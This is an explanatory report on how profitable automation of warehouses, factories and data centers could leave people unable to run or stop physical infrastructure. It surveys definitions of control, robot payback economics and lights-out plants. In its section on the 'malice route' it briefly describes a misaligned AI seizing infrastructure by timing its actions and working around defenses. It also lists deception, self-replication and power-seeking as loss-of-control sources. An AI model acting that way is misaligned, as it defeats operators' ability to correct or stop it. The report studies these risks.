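# How commercial automation of factories, logistics and data centers could cost people control of physical infrastructure

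## What it means to control physical infrastructure, and three ways to lose it

People depend on physical infrastructure such as factories, warehouses, ports, freight networks, power systems and data centers. Companies have automated parts of it for decades, and they now hand more of the remaining work to software, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots because it is profitable. Some researchers in AI safety and governance worry that these decisions, each lawful and sensible for the firm that makes it, could together leave people unable to control the systems that feed and supply them, even without a malfunction or a hostile act. Much of the writing on AI risk starts with one of those two events. Comparing these possibilities requires a definition of what it means to control a warehouse or a power plant.

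A hypothetical warehouse ships parcels for several hundred online shops. Ten years ago, each kind of product had its own shelf, and people walked the aisles with printed lists. Today software assigns each incoming item to any free bin, sends wheeled robots to fetch the bins, and books the trucks. Boots of one size are scattered across thousands of identical bins, and the software's database is the only record of where they are. The manager has a switch that stops everything, and both the law and her contract entitle her to use it. If she does, nothing ships until she turns the software back on. The forty remaining workers can free a jammed robot, but they have no way to find a pair of boots, and the aisles are too narrow for them to walk down.

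The software in this story works as advertised and stops when the manager tells it to. Whether she controls the warehouse depends on what "control" means.

### Control and the control loop

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. The paper defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. It excludes goals that come true by themselves, such as the sun rising each morning.

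They want a definition that fits governments and schoolteachers as well as machinery. For infrastructure, a narrower one is enough: *physical control* is the ability to decide what machines, plants and networks do in the world, and to make them do it. Their broader definition is still a useful reminder that control over machines matters because of the food, heat and goods people get from them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

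Chin and colleagues name four conditions for being in control. One is the ability to set goals and change them later. People can lose this ability even when nothing breaks. A company might buy an expensive AI system for one purpose and, when its needs change, keep the old goal because replacing the system would cost too much. During a flood, a warehouse manager might want to send hospital supplies out first and find that the software has no setting for that.

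Control also requires a working *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The loop can break at any step, for instance if a sensor is blocked, a rule no longer suits the circumstances or a valve jams. It can also run without a person. Chin and colleagues note that robots in factories and warehouses already carry out the actions, while a self-driving car performs the entire loop.

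Four kinds of automation matter most here. A *humanoid robot* is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human shape, built to work in places designed for people. A *lights-out factory* is a plant, or part of one, that runs without workers on the floor. *Automated logistics* means software, robots and vehicles that store, sort and move goods with little human handling. An *autonomous data center* is a building full of computers where software manages the power, cooling and workloads, and where machines may also do some of the repairs. In all four, people still tend to handle the *exceptions*, the situations that the automation cannot resolve itself.

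The system must also have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since an owner may limit a powerful heater's output to save fuel.

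Their main business example of lost capacity is Klarna, a financial technology company. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human agents. The company slowed its hiring and its headcount shrank. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started recruiting people again. The account rests on company statements and press reports, so it is hard to tell how much capacity Klarna had lost. It also concerns a call center, which could recover by hiring people who can talk to customers. A warehouse that has torn out its shelves and narrowed its aisles would take longer to return to human workers.

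Finally, the parts of a system need goals that fit the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can earn the bonus by scanning parcels there and then stealing them. Machines can also work against their owners' goals, even when nobody is dishonest. Two booksellers on Amazon once used automatic pricing programs that reacted to each other, which pushed the price of one book above $23 million, too high for anyone to sell it. Stricter rules are only a partial fix because they reduce capacity. For example, a driver who isn't allowed to change the route can't avoid a closed road.

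### Owning a system, stopping it, and doing without it

Chin and colleagues also express their definition in notation that is useful for the warehouse. For a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it, *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when the system can reliably achieve the goal. Someone controls *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for at least one system available to them.

While the company was installing its robots, the manager could ship the day's orders using either the robots or human pickers working from lists. Once the pickers and shelves were gone, she had only the robots. She still controls the goal "ship today's orders" as long as the software runs, but she has lost control of the goal "ship today's orders with the software off", because she now has no way to achieve it. She would have no reason to notice this loss on an ordinary day.

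Control of physical infrastructure can mean legal ownership, formal authority or the practical ability to do without the automated system, and these are easily confused. Legal ownership is title to the building and the robots, with a claim on the profits. A pension fund can own a warehouse without anyone at the fund knowing where it is. Formal authority is the right to stop the system, which belongs to the manager and perhaps to a safety regulator. The practical ability to do without the system depends on *human fallback*, meaning the staff, skills, tools and access needed to run the facility by hand when the automation is off. Automation can remove this fallback while leaving ownership and authority unchanged, so the loss may not appear in any deed or contract.

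Authority over a system is less useful than it seems if people have no other way to do the system's work, because using that authority means the work stops. *Loss of control* here therefore means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop systems that matter to them, or can do so only with consequences they will not accept.

The second half of that definition is open to dispute. A manager who could press the switch but prefers not to has arguably not lost control, since she has weighed the consequences and made a choice. People also depend on many things they could not replace by hand, and are mostly better off for it. Chin and colleagues give the example of matches, which have made people better at lighting fires even though hardly anyone can still light one by rubbing sticks together.

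The objection is right that dependence by itself is not a loss of control. People lose control when they can no longer change course. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level of the system. If one driver loses a truck, the delivery company sends another, but if an earthquake stops most of the trucks, the company has lost control of its deliveries. One warehouse that cannot run without its software is mainly a problem for its manager, because customers can order elsewhere, so a single firm's dependence falls well short of society losing control. If every warehouse in a region depends on its software in this way, customers may have nowhere else to order from, and shops would run out of food if people switched the software off.

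### Accident, malice and commerce

People have long sorted AI risks, usually, into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out a great deal, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system misbehaved. They added a third perspective, which they called structural, to cover how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it.

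Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railroads before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians dispute, the trains ran as designed but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They list the growing appeal of substituting capital for labor among the structural effects of AI. The three routes below are adapted from their division.

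The *accident route* is loss of control that begins with a fault, an error or an unforeseen interaction nobody intended. In the warehouse, a bad update might scramble the database of bin locations. The boundary of this route is blurry, because commercial pressure can lead people to remove the protection against a technical fault. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

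The *malice route* begins with a deliberate hostile act by people or by an AI system pursuing its own ends. For example, people used the malicious program Stuxnet to damage uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. A *misaligned AI*, one whose goals differ from those its developers or operators intended, also takes this route if it sets out to seize power.

This report counts an AI system that takes control of infrastructure against its developer's intentions under malice, though many authors would put it elsewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's accident category includes any harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI, treats loss of control as a malfunction risk, according to Computer Weekly. That makes sense from a developer's point of view, since the developer never meant to build such a system. But a port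 operator would face a system that times its actions and works around defenses, which is much more like an attack than a broken crane. The word "malice" does not imply that the machine feels hatred or anything else. An AI system that misreads an instruction and wrecks a conveyor belt falls under the accident route.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the intent behind a sudden AI takeover as "variable" because the system needs only the competence to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

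The *commercial route* is loss of control through ordinary business decisions to automate, without any malfunction or hostile act, as in the warehouse example but across an entire economy. Chin similarly describes gradual loss of control as unintended, non-linear and spread over many actors, so that no single decision accounts for the outcome. According to the wider thesis of *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as economies and states stop needing their labor. The commercial route is the part of that process that involves physical systems. It is also narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, which also covers nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict.

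Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests to him a problem for which no specific person or organization was in the wrong, which fits the commercial route well. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, notes that structural causes also lie behind many accidents and much misuse, so a separate class of structural risks would have vague edges. Sorting cases by how the loss begins, as the three routes do, removes some of this vagueness, but the categories still overlap, and the Uber crash would be hard to classify under any scheme.

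### Competing definitions of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ, and most would not cover the warehouse. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The mention of cost brings it closer to the definition used here, but it still requires an AI system that nobody controls, and the operator still controls the warehouse software.

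The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, covering risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller text, given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The list includes only properties and behaviors of the model, so it omits purchasing decisions that make a firm unable to work without it.

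The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its "authorised constraints" that the operator can neither contain the results nor restore an earlier safe state. The warehouse software stays within its constraints all day, so it doesn't meet this definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which quotes the definition, also quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

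Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to bring some order to this by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They grade an event by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they drew three degrees:

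- *Deviation* covers harm that is limited and easy to contain, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that they adapted from a US government risk assessment. They would rather not call this loss of control at all.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though possibly at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four fall here.

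The scale is more useful for comparing disasters than for assessing the commercial route. Lacking better data, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show a situation that does little harm now but is very hard to reverse, and a region full of such warehouses would be roughly that. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which it happened. But they leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", and their method needs an outcome with a monetary value, which would be only a saving on the day the imaginary warehouse lets its last picker go.

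## Why a company hands physical work to machines

A company that replaces its pickers with robots usually expects to save money. It can estimate how soon the robots will earn back their price with one line of arithmetic:

*payback time = purchase cost ÷ (wages saved per week − running and supervision cost per week)*

Running costs include repairs, software fees and electricity. Supervision costs are the pay of the people who watch the machines and deal with exceptions. If these costs together exceed the wages saved each week, the company never recovers the price of the machine, even if it was cheap.

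### The payback calculation

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an example in which buying a robot looks very profitable. The robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 over a 168-hour week, so it earns back its price in just under six weeks. It in effect replaces four full-time workers.

Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes a future in which AI can do the cognitive work that people do and factories build robots in the numbers they now build cars. His calculation also leaves out running costs. With illustrative figures harsher than his, a robot might work at half human speed for 80 hours a week and cost $400 a week in upkeep. It would do 40 hours' worth of human work each week, saving $1,200 in wages, or $800 after upkeep. The robot would still pay for itself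 in about 37 weeks.

Changing the harsher assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Case | Purchase cost | Hours of human work replaced per week | Weekly upkeep | Payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binder | $30,000 | 168 | none | 6 weeks |
| Harsher assumptions | $30,000 | 40 | $400 | 37 weeks |
| Price doubles | $60,000 | 40 | $400 | 75 weeks |
| Upkeep doubles | $30,000 | 40 | $800 | 75 weeks |
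| Work halves | $30,000 | 20 | $400 | 150 weeks |
| Work falls by two thirds | $30,000 | 13 | $400 | never |

The amount of useful work the robot does each week matters more than its price. If it does half as much work, the company needs four times as long to recover its money, because the savings shrink while the upkeep stays the same. Doubling the price only doubles that time. If the robot replaced just 13 hours of human work a week, the company would lose money even if the robot were free. Weekly work is speed multiplied by hours, so a slow robot can partly compensate by working nights.

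The cost of supervision can change the result just as much. An attendant paid $30 an hour for the same 80 hours costs $2,400 a week. If she looks after ten robots, that adds $240 a week to the cost of each and lengthens the harsher case to about 54 weeks. If she looks after only three, the saving disappears. A company therefore has a financial reason to give each attendant more robots, regardless of how much supervision they need.

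### What robots cost and how much they work

Humanoid robots already sell at Binder's price. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan (roughly $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites a Forbes calculation that the worldwide average was about $29,600 in the first half of 2026. However, about 70 percent of the humanoids in that period went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers, where they replaced few workers, if any.

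Humanoids' work is much further from Binder's example than their price is. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 worked a little over 1,250 hours in eleven months, or about 26 hours a week, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Even at full human speed, a $30,000 robot on that schedule with $400 of weekly upkeep would need about 79 weeks to pay for itself. The BMW robot loaded about 72 metal parts an hour, but it's hard to tell whether that is fast because carmakers publish almost no comparisons with people. Centrum.cz adds that nobody has yet publicly documented humanoids paying for themselves on a factory line.

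The assumed upkeep of $400 a week may also be too low. Infobae's *Robots humanoides* (2026) puts yearly support contracts at $10,000 to $30,000 per robot, and maintenance and spare parts can add $5,000 to $15,000. Together, these come to roughly $290 to $865 a week. Electricity adds less than $100 a year.

Agility Robotics, an American company, disclosed figures for its warehouse humanoid, Digit, before a planned stock market listing. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment, and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. If labor costs $30 an hour, a Digit working around the clock at human speed would pay for itself in about 51 weeks. At human speed for 80 hours a week, it would take almost two and a half years. At half speed for the same hours, it would take more than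 eight years, which is longer than the five years Agility assumes the robot will last.

Customers can also rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month after a $25,000 deployment fee. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* notes that buying ties up capital before the robot has done any work. Renting avoids most of this, so the customer only has to compare the monthly fee with the cost of labor. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) puts warehouse labor at $24 to $28 an hour, including payroll tax and benefits or a staffing agency's markup. At the monthly fee, a Digit working one shift a day costs about $49 an hour, roughly twice as much as a person. It matches the cost of labor if it works 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts a day.

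Sankar's comparison treats an hour of Digit's work as equal to an hour of a person's. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would need to work 600 to 700 hours a month to break even, out of about 730. A warehouse that is quiet in February might not have that much work for it.

These prices could fall quickly. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and Agility hopes to cut that to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year. But it would first have to sell thousands of robots while they are still expensive.

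### Reasons other than wages

Saving on wages is only one reason companies automate. A robot that takes a job the company can't fill saves no wages, but it produces output the company would otherwise have lost. In *The factory floor ran out of people* (Pedersen, 2026), an executive at a software vendor cites a figure that 69 percent of manufacturers are investing in robots to fill gaps in their workforce. He has an interest in that finding, but *Robots Fill the Labor Shortage at American Companies* (Davies, 2026), a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic, also lists labor shortages and dangerous work among American buyers' motives.

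A company can also save money by using machines instead of hiring more people. Amazon expects robots to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item it handles, according to Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), which relays New York Times reporting on internal documents. The number of people who know the work can then shrink through ordinary turnover, without layoffs.

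Automation doesn't always relieve a labor shortage. In *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, Zitz (2026) argues that it shifts the shortage from machine operators to the technicians who maintain the machines. He describes companies that bought automated warehouses and then could not run them without outside help. Such a company depends on a few specialists, who may work for the vendor, instead of many replaceable workers.

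Danger was a reason to use machines long before they were cheap. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, even though each machine still needed a person at the controls. According to Sellers, Tesla plans to sell its Optimus humanoid to outside customers first for industrial, dangerous, repetitive or around-the-clock jobs. Running robots at night also spreads their purchase price over more hours. Another reason, according to Pedersen, is consistency, since an inspection robot can apply the same standard to every part. Software can also reroute stock or reorder supplies faster than a planner can.

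A company may choose humanoid robots because they fit its existing building. Centrum.cz reports that most car plants have aisles, heights and grips designed for people, and that rebuilding them around conventional robots often costs more than the robots do. Humanoids would avoid that expense. They would also leave room for people to come back, unlike the narrow aisles of the imaginary warehouse.

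Some buyers want something other than labor. Agibot, a Chinese maker, rents out humanoids from 899 euros a day for uses such as guiding visitors at trade fairs, according to BGR's *Agibot Launches Humanoid Robot Rental Program (And The Price Might Surprise You)* (2026). A human guide would cost much less, so the customer is presumably paying for attention. Robot makers also want data. Binder describes how engineers train robots on recordings of people operating machines remotely, and a robot working in a real warehouse can supply more recordings. A maker may find it worthwhile to deploy a robot at a loss if the data improves the next model. The maker benefits first, but buyers can share in the gains. Agility's largest customer receives warrants, or rights to buy Agility's shares, as it puts more robots to work.

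### When rivals automate

So far the company has had a choice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes four incentives that could make automation hard to refuse. The paper is mainly about AI replacing cognitive labor, so the incentives apply unevenly to factories and warehouses.

Companies face *competitive pressure* to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. French data support part of this. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. The buyers' value added (sales minus purchased inputs) rose about 20 percent relative to similar firms, and their total hours of work rose about 11 percent. A ten-percentage-point rise in robot adoption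 among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in the firm's own employment. Its value added fell by about 2.1 percent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

So a manufacturer that declines to buy robots may lose business. The French results don't establish the cause, because firms with better prospects may have been more likely to buy robots. The study also covered only robots and costs, and did not test whether companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind competitors.

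*Scalability* favors machines because a company can copy trained software for the price of the computing, while each person needs years to learn a trade. The advantage is weaker in physical work because a logistics company can send a new picking program to a thousand sites overnight but still has to buy and install the arms. Scale helps more with the cost of learning to use robots, which a large company can spread over more machines. Sellers reports that Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial of its robot Digit. That comes to $5,000 per robot for a company that goes on to use 100, and $250,000 per robot for a small warehouse that needs two.

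Under *governance gaps*, Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, and that AI has few equivalents. Sankar's figures give some idea of the size of the gap. The median American warehouse laborer earns about $18.38 an hour but costs an employer $24 to $28, partly because of payroll tax and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues also write of a "regulatory vacuum", which is too strong for factories, where machines have long had to meet their own safety rules.

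*Anticipatory disinvestment* means that companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A college that expects robots to do most welding might close its welding course, and local firms that can't find welders then buy robots sooner. Of the four incentives, this one bears most directly on human fallback, because people can lose the skill before any robot has replaced them. This can happen even if the forecast is wrong and the robots arrive ten years late, because the college has already closed the course.

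### Who bears the loss of human fallback

A company that automates keeps the savings, but other people bear most of the harm from losing the option of having humans take over from the machines. Economists call such harm an externality.

Suppose the warehouse could keep ten trained pickers and a set of ordinary shelves in reserve. At $30 an hour for 40 hours a week, the pickers would cost $624,000 a year. If the software fails badly once in ten years, the failure would cost the warehouse $1 million and its customers and the surrounding region $10 million, unless the reserve crew is there to prevent all of it. The crew would therefore save the company an average of $100,000 a year, and save everyone together, including the company, $1.1 million a year. The company would lose money by keeping the pickers, so it lets them go, even though the total savings would exceed their wages.

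The warehouse's owner bears part of the cost of a stoppage through lost sales, and so has some reason to prepare. A hospital might also pay extra for a supplier with a manual backup. Charging everyone else who benefits is harder, because a town's shoppers gain from a working warehouse whether or not they helped pay for its reserve crew.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer a formal model of firms that automate too much under competition. The externality in their model is lost customers, since workers who lose their wages buy less from every firm. *N* identical firms make the same product, and each chooses the fraction α of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage *w* minus the machine's cost. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. The demand lost per automated task is

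ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

where η is the fraction of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the firms' product. The firms share total demand equally, so each loses only ℓ/*N* when it automates a task and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm automates until the next task no longer pays, which happens at

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and choose α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. Because they decide separately, they automate too much by ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

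For example, with seven firms, a wage of 1, a machine cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1, we get *s* = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all of them would have earned the highest profits at 35 percent, so owners lose as well as workers. Firms do this even when they foresee the result, because a firm that holds back still suffers from its rivals' layoffs and gives up its own savings. The problem gets worse with more competition and does not arise under a monopoly.

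The model has one sector, one period and identical firms throughout. In its basic form, owners also spend none of their income on the product. If they spend part of their profits on it, or if wages fall as firms automate, the excess automation shrinks but usually survives. It grows if machines also produce more than the workers they replace. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would instead automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the result as a weakness in how markets work, and do not say that it is already doing large-scale damage.

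Much the same reasoning would apply if ℓ stood for the loss of people who could take over when machines fail. But a monopolist could no longer be relied on to avoid the harm, because it would ignore much of the harm to customers who have nowhere else to go. The loss would also grow as more warehouses in a region dropped their pickers, so a regulator judging each decision separately would find little wrong with the early ones.

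*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automation can weaken the passing on of skills. Each person in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices learn tacit knowledge, which can't be fully written down, by working beside an expert. When machines take over routine tasks, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer novices. Some novices therefore learn from less skilled experts and later teach less well themselves. Growth can slow as a result, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The market doesn't correct this because novices get their training in exchange for their labor. They can't borrow against their future skills or accept a wage below zero, so they can't offer the top experts enough to take them on.

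But Ide also says that automation spreads experts' knowledge faster if it saves them enough time to run more projects and take on more novices. His model measures skill by what it adds to ordinary production, though, and the ability to run a plant by hand in an emergency adds nothing to that. Markets probably undersupply this ability even more than the skills in his model.

### Evidence that automation is slow to pay

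Automation often doesn't pay, at least at first, though all these arguments assume that it does. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, and found that greater use of AI was associated with lower productivity in the short run. The average effect was small, a drop of 1.33 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use. A second method, designed to separate cause from correlation, gave a loss of about 44 percent, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not treat it as typical. Profits and employment also fell.

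Older plants did worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from dropping structured management practices that had worked well. A plant can evidently lose useful know-how while adopting AI and get little in return for some time.

Early adopters that survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, greater AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. This pattern favors companies that can afford several bad years. The results are preliminary and predate today's AI models and humanoids, so losses may differ in size now, but reorganizing a plant around new machines is still likely to be expensive.

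The market for humanoids is at an earlier stage. The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028, Sellers reports. Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Sankar calculates that nearly two thirds of the sales went to parties with ties to the company. Its order book of more than $300 million is a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on Agility meeting certain milestones, according to GeekWire. For now, investors are paying for much of this automation. Their funding could put robots into warehouses before the robots would pay for themselves, and it could end abruptly if investors lose patience.

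Poor returns therefore do slow commercial automation, and most companies will keep their workers where a machine would never pay for itself. But even if few companies automate, they can run a large share of the economy. About 1 percent of the French manufacturers studied bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Among the largest 1 percent of firms by sales in each industry, 13 percent bought robots, while almost none of the smallest fifth did.

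## Factories and humanoid robots

The French figures end in 2015, and factories have bought millions of robots since then. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 (59 percent) in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, which came second. The number in operation rose by only about 410,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots in effect replaced old ones. The IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

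China no longer leads when robots are counted per worker. An earlier IFR release reported 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in China, compared with 307 in the United States, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. Even South Korea therefore had about eight manufacturing employees for each robot, and China had about sixty.

It is hard to estimate the share of factory work that machines control from these numbers. One welding robot may do the work of several welders, while another robot only moves boxes a short distance. The count also leaves out computer-controlled machine tools, conveyors and the control systems of mills and refineries. And the IFR's headline figures don't separate robots that repeat a fixed motion from robots that compute their own motions, although the two types affect who makes decisions very differently.

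### Programmed motion and learned models

Most factory robot arms repeat a motion that an engineer has set in advance. For example, to program an arm to move a sheet of metal from a rack to a welding fixture, the engineer guides it through the job, stores a series of positions and adds conditions, such as waiting for a signal that the fixture is empty. The controller then measures the angle of each joint many times a second, compares it with the stored path and corrects the motors. This is a complete control loop, but it only sets how hard each motor works. The engineer has already decided where to grip the sheet. If the sheet lies five centimeters too far to the left, the gripper misses it and a technician has to come. Many arms now use a camera to find the sheet and adjust the path, but an engineer still writes the rule for adjusting it.

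A robot steered by a learned model doesn't follow a stored path. Several humanoid makers use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the sheet in the fixture" and produces movements. Instead of programming the movements, developers train the model on many recordings of the task, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles the recorded movements. If the sheet is upside down, the model produces a grip that no engineer chose, beforehand or at the time, so the decision is automated as well as the movement.

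Mistakes are also harder to correct, because a technician can't just edit a stored position. Someone has to collect better examples, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, describes newer models that also predict how a scene will change as the robot acts, which makes them more reliable when their surroundings change.

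Toyota is developing a learning robot called ELEY, which has wheels and two-fingered hands. Workers put on attachments shaped like its fingers and repeat a job while the robot watches. In September 2026, after two weeks and about 1,500 training runs, it could fold T-shirts almost perfectly, according to 李's *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人* (2026), a Chinese report based on Nikkei Asia. Toyota plans to share the training data among its roughly 60 plants, so that robots at every plant can learn a skill taught at one. Later the robots could teach new employees, and might pass on skills they learned from workers who have since retired.

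The learned models that control robots still make only small decisions, such as how to fold a shirt. Scheduling software can make larger ones, such as how many shirts the plant produces, so people may have given up considerable control over a plant even if every robot arm in it repeats a fixed motion.

Toyota's wider plans suggest that conventional machines will remain the majority for years. The group expects to need about 400,000 robots from 2028, 150,000 of them in Toyota's own plants and the rest at its affiliates. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be ordinary industrial equipment, some of it to replace aging machines. Toyota has not yet approved the spending, which it estimates at about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year.

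### Inside lights-out factories

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controllers, runs the best-known lights-out production. The company's description on its factories web page is fairly modest, mentioning "long hours of continuous unmanned machining" at its headquarters site in Oshino. At another site, Mibu, robots carry out every process from machining parts to final testing, and an automatic transport system links the processes.

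*Direct input and output system*, a paper based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, describes a FANUC manufacturing system that runs unattended for 720 hours (30 days). Mori created its material-handling equipment, which the paper treats as being as essential as the robots. A machine tool can run unattended overnight only if equipment brings it the next piece of metal. To run for a month, the plant presumably needs a month's supply within reach of the machines, and someone has to restock it afterward. People also design and program the lines, do preventive maintenance and supervise remotely, according to the trade magazine Industrial Automation India.

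The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi opened a highly automated plant in Beijing in 2024. New Atlas reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, announced that "100% of the key processes are automated." BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* went further, describing a plant with no human workers on site.

Schmidt toured the plant at Xiaomi's invitation and reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (2026) that it is 81 percent automated. A line that makes 600 phones an hour has 220 employees, while a conventional line makes 300 an hour with about 450. Xiaomi therefore uses roughly a quarter as much labor per phone, if both staff figures are counted the same way. That is a very large saving, but the line still employs 220 people in a factory that supposedly has none. Much of the gap arises because making a phone takes more than 200 steps and Lei's claim covers only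 the "key" ones. People still clean camera lenses under a microscope, for example.

Accounts of who solves problems in the plant differ too. In a post that TechSpot reproduced, Lei called the software the factory's "brain" and credited it with "proactively solving issues." On Schmidt's tour, the software detected deviations and sounded an alarm, and technicians then stepped in. Both accounts could be accurate if the software corrects small deviations itself and alerts technicians when a machine breaks. Xiaomi wrote the software and developed about 4,000 of the machines itself, and it can convert a line to a new phone in ten hours instead of a week. A company that bought its software and machines from a supplier might not be able to change them so easily.

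Other lights-out plants keep people in different places. Xinhua's *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, describes a Shenyang Machine Tool workshop with almost nobody in sight at ten at night. Driverless carts bring the workpieces, and robotic arms clamp them into about a dozen large machining centers. Before automation, one worker could look after only one or two machines and had to load them by hand. The plant also has an AI system that raises an alarm if it detects someone smoking, which suggests that people still go in.

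At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect the equipment and sweep the floor around two large ball mills, which grind the ore. Staff direct the whole process from a control center two kilometers away, so people can still make the decisions when the factory floor is empty. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* describes a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands where nine employees work on site with 128 robotic arms. They check quality, repair and calibrate the arms, and reprogram them when Philips introduces a new shaver.

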